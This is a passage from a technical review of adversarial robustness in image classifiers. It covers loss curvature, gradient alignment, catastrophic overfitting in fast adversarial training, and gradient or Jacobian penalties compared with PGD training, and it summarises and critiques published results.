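and equals this value if the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature.

With $c=1$ and a gradient of length 1, the first-order estimate of the distance is $c/\|g\|_2=1$ at any curvature. The formula that includes curvature gives 0.5 for a curvature of 4, 0.33 for 12 and 0.2 for 40. At high curvature, the gradient has little effect on the distance. If the curvature $\nu$ is 40 and the gradient shrinks to zero, the distance grows only from 0.20 to 0.22, while the first-order estimate becomes infinite.

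This result is compatible with the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present it as a reversal of that view. A linear loss with a steep slope is easy to attack, and for any given slope, upward curvature makes the attack easier.

### Measuring curvature

The Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, so researchers avoid computing it in full. They use the fact that multiplying it by a vector $z$ takes only one extra gradient:

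$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

Repeating this multiplication gives the largest eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of ordinary networks in this way on 100 test images and found a few large eigenvalues and thousands close to zero.

The step $h$ must not be too small, because a ReLU network is exactly linear close to almost every image, and the only curvature in the loss there comes from the softmax. The exact Hessian is then the Fisher information matrix that Zhang and colleagues used, which depends only on the Jacobian and the class probabilities. That may be why Jung and colleagues found that the Hessian ranked architectures much as the Jacobian norm did. With a larger $h$, the formula also includes the changes in the gradient that accumulate as the image crosses from one linear region to the next.

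A cheaper check compares the directions of two gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big),$$

averaged over images and over random perturbations $\eta$ within the budget. It is 1 for a linear loss and about 0.22 in the two-pixel example.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, relate this kind of cosine to the Hessian. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

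$$1-\cos\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\bigg\|\Big(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|_2}\Big)_{\perp g}\bigg\|_2^2 ,$$

where the subscript means that only the part at right angles to the gradient counts. For an FGSM step of 0.01 in the two-pixel example, this gives 0.08, close to the exact value of 0.07.

A cosine can indicate whether a single step points in a good direction, but not how much damage an attack will do. If the loss rose by $d_1+20d_1^2$, the gradient would become five times longer on the way to the edge of the budget without turning. The cosine between its two ends would be 1 and FGSM would find the best attack, but the loss would rise by 0.3, three times the predicted amount. The opposite error is also possible. Because the formula divides by the length of the gradient, dividing the original two-pixel loss by 100 leaves every cosine unchanged but cuts the greatest possible damage from 0.5 to 0.005.

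All these checks, apart from the exact Hessian of a ReLU network, need gradients away from the unperturbed image, so none of them is a first-order measure. The unperturbed image may also be an unusually bad place to measure the gradient. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, compared the gradients at successive points of an iterative search on a CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks. The gradients agreed least near the original image and agreed more as the search went on. This is indirect evidence about real attacks, because the search lowered the score of the class the network initially rated least likely, rather than the score of the correct class.

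### How curved are trained networks?

The proofs for random networks depend on a gradient that barely changes within the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide a simple test of whether this is still true after training. They ran attacks of increasing length on a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, then trained it for 20 more epochs on DeepFool's adversarial examples and attacked it again. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

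| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

On the ordinary network, FGSM missed adversarial examples that PGD found for more than a third of the test images. This is a large effect of curvature for a budget half the usual size for CIFAR-10. On the fine-tuned network, the gap between the two attacks was only four percentage points, and the Hessian's eigenvalues were much smaller.

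The gradient also tends to align with the direction in which the loss curves most. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the two on the ordinary network and 0.90 on the fine-tuned one, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The first-order prediction is therefore likely to become inaccurate quickly as an attacker follows the gradient.

Adversarial training reduces curvature only if the training attack takes enough steps. Qin and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 architecture with between 1 and 16 steps of PGD and measured the linearisation error at 8/255. With one or two steps, the error was around 10 and the networks had no accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, the error was around 0.1 and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of only 2.3,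 so an error of 10 makes the damage formula useless. An error of 0.1 is small enough for the formula to be informative about most images.

### Training against curvature

Low curvature might make adversarially trained networks robust, or it might only be a side effect of whatever does. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature directly, without adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation or CURE, adds the penalty

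$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

to the training loss, where $z$ is a vector of length one in the FGSM direction. They applied it to two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
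| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| Wide ResNet, under PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |

The gain was not an artefact of masked gradients. On the wide network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less successful than PGD. Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network with a stronger attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn from 20 random starts. The network kept 37.57% accuracy, compared with 39.76% under an ordinary 20-step attack. CURE networks they trained themselves with a smooth activation function kept about 45%.

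The experiment doesn't fully separate curvature from gradient size, however. A loss that is small and nearly linear can't also be steep, because it would become negative on the downhill side. In symbols, for any perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker could make in either direction,

$$0\le L(x)-|\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta|+\gamma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*\le L(x)+\gamma .$$

A network with a low loss and a low linearisation error must also have a small gradient. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound for cross-entropy and conclude that penalising $\gamma$ should be enough to make a network robust. CURE probably shrank its networks' gradients too, which may explain some of their robustness.

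Qin and colleagues based a defence on the linearisation error, called local linearity regularisation (LLR). Each training step runs a short search for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, then penalises both the error there and the change in loss that the gradient predicts for that perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best LLR network kept 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack. Networks with the same design kept 49.79% after adversarial training, 50.53% after TRADES and 45.51% after CURE.

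On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under attack on 1,000 images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It used two search steps instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, LLR no longer had an advantage. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for a published adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

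Without the gradient penalty, leaving just the linearity penalty, LLR's accuracy under attack fell only from 51.13% to 49.38% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, but from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Most of LLR's advantage over adversarial training on ImageNet therefore depended on also penalising the gradient.

The LLR networks also lost little accuracy when the attack became stronger, as linear networks should. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points between the weakest and strongest attacks with LLR, and by 5.6 with adversarial training. The method's designers reported these figures, although they tuned their attacks to lower accuracy as much as they could.

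### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest demonstration of curvature making first-order predictions fail comes from a training failure. Training on FGSM examples takes much less compute than training on PGD examples, but researchers had long dismissed it because the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that these networks often do become robust to PGD at first, then suddenly lose nearly all of that robustness, which they named catastrophic overfitting.

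Small changes to the training attack determine whether the collapse occurs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, that Wong and colleagues measured under 50-step PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
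| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The collapse works as a natural experiment because only the weights change, over a short stretch of training, while the architecture, images and training method stay the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one FGSM-trained network through it. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone using only a single-step attack would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, which means that a single gradient step had been nearly as damaging as the multi-step attack. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the collapse.

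The gradient norm might not have been misleading in the same way. It increased in the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on single-step examples, even though the gradient's direction became useless.

### Why does the collapse happen?

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it exposes the network to perturbations throughout the allowed region. Without a random start, FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of that region, where every pixel changes by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving each perturbation to a corner. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so a network can become robust without seeing perturbations from the interior.

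Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Part of the gradient step cancels the random one, and clipping removes some of the rest. With the step of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommended, the perturbation is about as long as one from FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start, and the linear approximation is more accurate over that shorter distance. Training with this shorter FGSM step did about as well as training with the random start, reaching 45.35% accuracy compared with 45.60%. Training with the full FGSM step and no random start reached 36.35%. Training stopped early for any of the three networks whose robustness began to collapse.

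If this explanation is right, a random start should only delay the collapse until larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. They also reproduced the collapse in networks with one convolutional layer, so it doesn't require depth or a large number of weights. In these networks, a single filter could make the loss strongly nonlinear around an image.

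Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards gradient alignment. FGSM training with this term did not collapse at the larger budgets they tested, and came close to ten-step PGD training. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the drop in alignment alone. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) similarly penalises the linearisation error, and also rescales the attack step.

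However, an explicit penalty may not be necessary. Teymourian and colleagues and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) both describe N-FGSM, a 2022 method by de Jorge and colleagues that starts from stronger random noise and doesn't clip the result. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound*, this is enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise helps only by making perturbations shorter, because adding independent noise to a gradient step without clipping makes the perturbation longer on average. It fits better with the idea that the collapse requires a loss of local linearity, since noise could keep the loss nearly linear without a penalty term. It also shows that forcing gradients to align is not the only way to prevent the collapse.

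### Warning signs before the collapse

The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training perturbations already lower the loss instead of raising it. For those images, the gradient predicts the wrong sign of the change in loss. Penalising such cases prevented the collapse in the thesis's experiments.

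Teymourian and colleagues varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although both steps follow the same direction. So for some images, the smaller perturbation was adversarial and the larger one was not. The network had become robust to perturbations near the training size but was vulnerable to some smaller ones. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

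PertAlign, a warning signal, is the cosine between the gradient used to create a training perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. FGSM training already computes almost everything PertAlign needs, so measuring it adds very little computation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. SORA, the training method proposed with PertAlign, uses a closely related quantity to choose the next attack's step size, taking smaller steps when the loss becomes more curved.

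Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved an FGSM-trained network's weights every few dozen batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD accuracy collapsed only afterwards. We would expect this order if curvature caused the failure, but a change in the weights could also have caused both the decline and the collapse.

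Pan traces the collapse to such a change. On a straight line from the running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the weights after the collapse, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to steer the optimiser back towards the robust weights.

Even a multi-step attack can miss the collapse if it is too weak. When Pan used only three PGD steps of 2/255, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, but ten steps broke the network. Three steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 6/255, too little to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from the original image.

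Pan also reports a rare result about individual images. Those with smaller margins before the collapse tended to lose their robustness first, and images lost robustness in a similar order in a separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48). The margin uses no derivatives, but it helped predict which images would become vulnerable as the loss surface changed.

Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Either explanation could hold for a network whose loss has also become highly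 curved.

### Can gradient alignment rank networks?

A fall in alignment within one training run is a useful warning. In a 2026 study of clothing images, Durgule tested whether alignment also distinguishes more robust networks from less robust ones. Durgule trained three copies of a small network, one on ordinary images and two on a mixture of ordinary and PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

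| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule then measured the cosine between successive gradients during an attack. At the first step, this cosine averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2. The loss rose to similar final averages on both networks, 0.388 and 0.440. Since their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points, Durgule concludes that neither gradient alignment nor the loss curve reliably indicates robustness.

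But the alignments and losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. We would expect networks that are about equally robust at that budget to have similar loss curves. The similarity doesn't show that the loss fails to separate the networks at 0.2, where one of them breaks down. The study's title, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, is therefore broader than this comparison supports.

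The same problem affects the measure the study recommends instead, the number of steps before an image is misclassified. The study reports that this measure clearly separates the two networks at a budget of 0.1. But about 85% of the images that one network classified correctly, and 89% for the other, were still classified correctly after the attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy). With so few images failing on either network, the number of steps to failure can't separate them by much.

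The evidence does support a narrower conclusion, that alignment alone does not determine robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, two networks had nearly the same robust accuracy but very different alignments, and the slightly more robust one had the lower alignment. Durgule suggests that training at the wider budget made the loss flatter. That would fit the two-pixel example divided by 100, where the gradient turns just as quickly but is too small to do much damage. Checking this would require the gradients' lengths as well as their cosines.

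The evidence covers one small architecture and one simple image dataset, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack. The study recorded attacks at both budgets, so comparing alignment with accuracy at 0.2 would not require training new networks.

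## Does training for small gradients protect against multi-step attacks?

Training for small gradients can protect against multi-step attacks, at least in large image classifiers with smooth activation functions. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet network with a penalty on its input gradient and no adversarial examples. It kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for a PGD-trained network of the same design. Earlier tests of gradient penalties found smaller gains, used weaker attacks, or both.

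Penalizing the gradient during training tests whether small gradients cause robustness. If small gradients are enough to make a network robust, the penalty should raise accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. Comparing existing networks can't establish causation, because PGD training might shrink gradients and improve robustness through separate mechanisms.

Training for small gradients is a harsher test of the measure than using it to predict robustness. Optimising for small gradients can produce flat spots and extreme confidence, which mask gradients, and ordinary training is less likely to do this. The gradient norm could therefore rank ordinary networks well and still be a poor training target. Even if the penalised network becomes robust, the cause might be something else that the penalty changed, such as the curvature.

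### How to penalise a derivative

A penalised network minimises $L+\lambda\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its weight. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed an input-gradient penalty in 2017, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, proposed one on the Jacobian of the logits:

$$\Omega_{\text{gradient}}=\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2,\qquad \Omega_{\text{Jacobian}}=\|J\|_F .$$

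To reduce the first penalty, the optimiser needs its derivative with respect to every weight $\theta_j$. With $g=\nabla_x L$, this is

$$\frac{\partial \|g\|_2^2}{\partial\theta_j}=2\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_i}.$$

The program computes $g$ with one backward pass, recording the arithmetic, and then runs a second backward pass through that record, without building the full table of mixed second derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun described this technique, double backpropagation, in 1992 as a way to improve generalisation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for training with three PGD steps.

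Hoffman and colleagues limit the computation needed for the Jacobian penalty by estimating the Jacobian's norm from random projections. Jakubovitz and Giryes instead add the penalty only in a second phase of training, after the network is accurate.

A network can reduce the penalty on either the Jacobian norm or the loss-gradient norm by rescaling its logits, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Shrinking the Jacobian this way lowers the network's confidence, which cross-entropy discourages, while shrinking the loss gradient raises confidence, which cross-entropy rewards on correctly classified images.

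Jakubovitz and Giryes justify their penalty with the DeepFool estimate of the distance to the boundary. For any rival class $k$, the norm of $\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F$, so

$$\hat\Delta(x)\ge\frac{\min_{k\ne y}(z_y-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}.$$

A smaller Jacobian raises this lower limit as long as the margin doesn't shrink with it. However, the limit applies to the first-order estimate of the distance, not the true distance.

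### Tests on small networks

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested both penalties on small convolutional networks. The table gives the average perturbation that DeepFool needed to change the class, as a percentage of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.67 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial | 22.38 | 1.23 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 23.43 | 1.43 |
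| Jacobian penalty | 34.24 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 36.29 | 6.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance and changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For adversarial training, the study used the early method of Goodfellow and colleagues instead of PGD training, which makes the comparison less impressive. Its other attacks were FGSM and one that changes a single pixel at a time, so the results don't show how much accuracy either penalty would preserve under PGD.

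The study's measurements suggest that the penalty lowered the Jacobian's norm more than it raised robustness. On MNIST, the average Frobenius norm fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but the DeepFool distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. One likely reason is that the margins shrank along with the Jacobian. The penalty also seems to have reduced the norm most at the images themselves. From an image to its DeepFool perturbation, the norm rose by 75% on the penalised network and by 34% on the ordinary one.

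Adversarial training, by contrast, left the Jacobian norm at the original images unchanged, at 0.141, but lowered it at the perturbed images from 0.188 to 0.143. The DeepFool distance rose by 8%, an improvement that the norm at the original images would not have predicted.

### The direction that a gradient penalty can miss

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give a theoretical reason to expect input-gradient penalties to fail against multi-step attacks. Consider an attacker who tries to change the logits as much as possible, by maximising $\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2$. If the logits are linear within the budget, this equals $\|J\delta\|_2$, and its gradient with respect to $\delta$ is

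$$\frac{J^\top J\,\delta}{\|J\delta\|_2}.$$

An attacker who takes very large steps along this gradient, rescaling the perturbation after each one, is repeatedly multiplying $\delta$ by $J^\top J$. This is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. Suppose $J$ stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the perturbation starts as an equal mixture of the two. After one step the mixture is 9 to 1, and after two steps it is 81 to 1. The attack converges on the dominant singular vector, the input direction that changes the logits most. Training the network to resist this attack therefore penalises the spectral norm of its Jacobian.

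The theorem of Roth and colleagues extends this to attacks limited in an $\ell_p$ norm that maximise the change in the logits in an $\ell_q$ norm, where $p$ and $q$ can each be 1, 2 or $\infty$. PGD training against such an attack is equivalent to penalising the operator norm

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

at each training image. The equivalence is exact only if the budget is so small that no ReLU switches on or off anywhere within it, and if the PGD steps are infinitely large. The attack must also maximise the change in the logits, whereas ordinary PGD training maximises the cross-entropy loss. Real budgets break the first condition, but Roth and colleagues found that the Jacobian of their adversarially trained networks stayed nearly constant across the training budget, so the equivalence may still hold approximately.

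An input gradient is a single product, $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and almost 0 to three classes, and the first is correct. Then $u$ is about $(-0.1,\,0.1,\,0)$, and the input gradient is about $0.1(\nabla_x z_2-\nabla_x z_1)$. A penalty on this gradient puts almost no limit on how steeply the third logit can rise. An attacker targeting the third class could exploit that slope even if the network were linear.

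Roth and colleagues also expect a Frobenius penalty to work less well than a spectral one, because it acts on all the singular values rather than specifically on the largest. They compared neither an input-gradient penalty nor a Frobenius penalty with their other training methods, so their case against both is theoretical.

One study trained networks with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each image, tuned to give the same clean accuracy as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the two methods produced equally robust networks under a ten-step attack, for both a seven-layer network and a much larger wide ResNet. A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which doesn't depend on the images, barely helped. In all the trained networks, the attack's perturbations aligned most closely with the Jacobian's dominant singular vectors.

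On balance, these experiments support first-order penalties. The spectral norm at the unperturbed image is a first-order measure, and penalising it worked as well as PGD training. However, Roth and colleagues favoured a version that compares the logits at the image with those a short distance away, so this penalty may also have reduced some curvature. The spectral penalty doesn't save computation, because finding the dominant direction takes about as many passes as a PGD attack.

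*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) cites this theorem as the motivation for another penalty, on the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian. This norm is the largest $\ell_2$ norm of any row. The Jacobian is arranged with one row for each pixel value, so the penalty limits the influence of the most influential pixel value. The table compares this penalty with the Frobenius penalty of Hoffman and colleagues on a wide ResNet, showing accuracy in percent under two-step PGD at 2/255, averaged over three training runs.

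| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| Frobenius | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Two-to-infinity | 14.5 | 23.4 |

Two steps are too few to establish gains this small, because a longer attack would lower every figure and could remove the differences. The penalties may also have been weak. Strong protection usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.7% with the Frobenius penalty and 75.5% without it. The new penalty also isn't well matched to the attack. It limits the most influential pixel value, which under the theorem corresponds to training against $\ell_1$ attacks, but the test used an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

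### Nearly matching PGD training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much stronger penalty and a much stronger attack. They started from a pretrained Swin-B, a transformer for images, and trained it for 100 epochs to minimise

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$ converts the budget to the scale of the network's inputs. If both weights were 1, this would be the damage formula's estimate of the loss under the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack. The method is therefore close to adversarial training with a first-order prediction in place of the attack. The table compares it with ordinary training and with three-step PGD training at 4/255. Accuracies are in percent.

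| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network took 63% as long to train per batch. A heavier penalty raised its accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered its clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

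Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy under 100-step PGD also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew to 32/255, as expected when the attack is working.

The gap between the two methods widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. We would expect this if the penalty controlled the slope at the image better than the curvature further away. However, the PGD network was trained at 4/255, and training it at a smaller budget might have widened the gap at that budget. The penalty probably also reduced curvature, because a small gradient at the image would not have been enough to withstand AutoAttack at 4/255 if the loss had stayed as curved as it usually is after ordinary training.

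Smooth activation functions seem to be one reason the penalty worked here. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs, which have a similar shape but bend gradually near zero. After brief fine-tuning to restore accuracy, they trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD. AutoAttack again had a budget of 4/255, and accuracies are in percent.

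| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| PGD training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| PGD training | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| PGD training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

A network with one hidden layer shows what might go wrong with ReLUs. Its output and input gradient are

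$$z(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\varphi(w_k\cdot x),\qquad \nabla_x z=\sum_k a_k\,\varphi'(w_k\cdot x)\,w_k ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function. For a ReLU, $\varphi'$ is either 0 or 1, and its own derivative is zero almost everywhere. Double backpropagation therefore gives the optimiser no information about how a change in the weights would switch neurons on or off, even though each switch makes the input gradient jump. With a smooth activation, $\varphi'$ changes gradually and the optimiser can take that change into account. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the optimiser's difficulty with a penalty that isn't smooth.

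The penalised ReLU network reached only 17% clean accuracy, so its training had failed. The result doesn't show that an accurate ReLU network with small gradients would be easy to attack. The researchers also found that training smooth networks could fail without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Some earlier gradient penalties may therefore have performed poorly because they were hard to optimise rather than because small gradients offer little protection. The ImageNet comparison covers only one transformer design and one training recipe.

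### Gradient norms after training for small gradients

Even where the penalty works, it can make the gradient norm less useful for comparing networks. On 1,000 validation images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the PGD-trained transformer had a slightly larger average gradient than the most robust penalised transformer. Ranking the two by gradient norm would favour the penalised network, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.6 points lower.

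Misclassified images help explain this. The PGD-trained network had large gradients on most of the images it misclassified without an attack, while the penalised network had small gradients on many of its errors. Small gradients on these images lower the average gradient size but don't improve robust accuracy, because the images are already misclassified.

The same problem affects a comparison of images within one network. On a public PGD-trained Swin-B, the average gradient norm was 11.0 on images the network still classified correctly under ten-step PGD and 75.9 on the rest. Clean accuracy was 77% and accuracy under attack was 59%, so the network had already misclassified more than half of the second group before the attack. The difference in gradient norm therefore does not by itself show that gradients can identify vulnerable images. A fair test would use only images classified correctly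 before the attack and measure how well the gradient norm predicts which of them the network misclassifies under attack.

Gradient masking can make a network look robust on individual images where it is not. With an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison, ten-step PGD failed on about 25 of 10,000 images, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of those. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the others.

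Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer so that the gradients of its likely classes' logits lined up with the edges in the image. The penalty used only the cosine between the gradients and the edges, so it targeted the gradients' pattern and not their length. The network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 60% of the accuracy that PGD training achieved. The gradients may also have become shorter as a side effect, so this doesn't prove that their pattern protects the network independently of their length.

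### Does PGD training push sensitivity into other directions?

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026; revised from an April 2026 preprint) argues that the size of the Jacobian can improve while the distribution of sensitivity across directions gets worse. According to the paper, PGD training suppresses sensitivity in the direction of the attack but can leave it unchanged, or even increase it, in other directions.

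The evidence comes mainly from a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. PGD training at 4/255 reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the network's internal representation from 34.58 to 2.99. But the classes became less well separated relative to their spread. The average distance between images of the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres, rose from 1.093 to 1.353. Training the representation to stay the same under random noise gave the lowest (best) ratio, 0.904, with a Frobenius norm of 8.08. The PGD figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from one.

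These results don't show that sensitivity moved to other directions. The layout score on clean images measures how the classes are arranged, not how the representation responds to perturbation. Rajput also reports the score after adding random noise, which tests many directions at once. At the highest noise level, the score rose from 1.093 to 2.468 on the ordinary network but only from 1.353 to 1.892 on the PGD-trained one. By that test, PGD training made the arrangement less sensitive to noise.

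The Frobenius norm adds up sensitivity over all directions, so its fall also limits how much sensitivity could have moved from some directions to others. Sensitivity could have grown in directions where it was previously low, but most of the total must have disappeared. Roth and colleagues measured the Jacobian's singular values directly on 200 test images and found that PGD training reduced them substantially. PGD also recomputes its direction throughout training, so if a new direction became the most sensitive, later attacks would tend to find it.

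Rajput argues formally that PGD training pushes the ratio of the squared Frobenius norm to the squared sensitivity in the attacked direction towards 1. This is backwards, because reducing sensitivity in the attacked direction shrinks the denominator and raises the ratio, unless the numerator falls just as fast. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the remaining sensitivity was in the attacked direction.

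The more general concern, that an average over directions can hide the worst one, is still valid. For a Jacobian with $K$ logits and at least as many pixel values, the size of the possible error is known:

$$\frac{\|J\|_F}{\sqrt K}\;\le\;\|J\|_2\;\le\;\|J\|_F .$$

With ten classes, if one network's Jacobian has a Frobenius norm more than 3.16 times another's, its spectral norm must also be larger. At smaller ratios, the network with the larger Frobenius norm can have the smaller spectral norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes reduced the average Frobenius norm 4.4-fold on MNIST, which guarantees that the average spectral norm fell too. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the guarantee requires a 32-fold difference, so the Frobenius norm is much less informative about sensitivity in the worst direction.

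## When does a bound on derivatives guarantee robustness?

A bound on derivatives guarantees robustness when it holds throughout a region around the image, not just at the image. If the margin can't fall faster than a known rate anywhere in the region, no attack that stays inside it, however many steps it takes, can change the class with a perturbation smaller than the image's margin divided by that rate.

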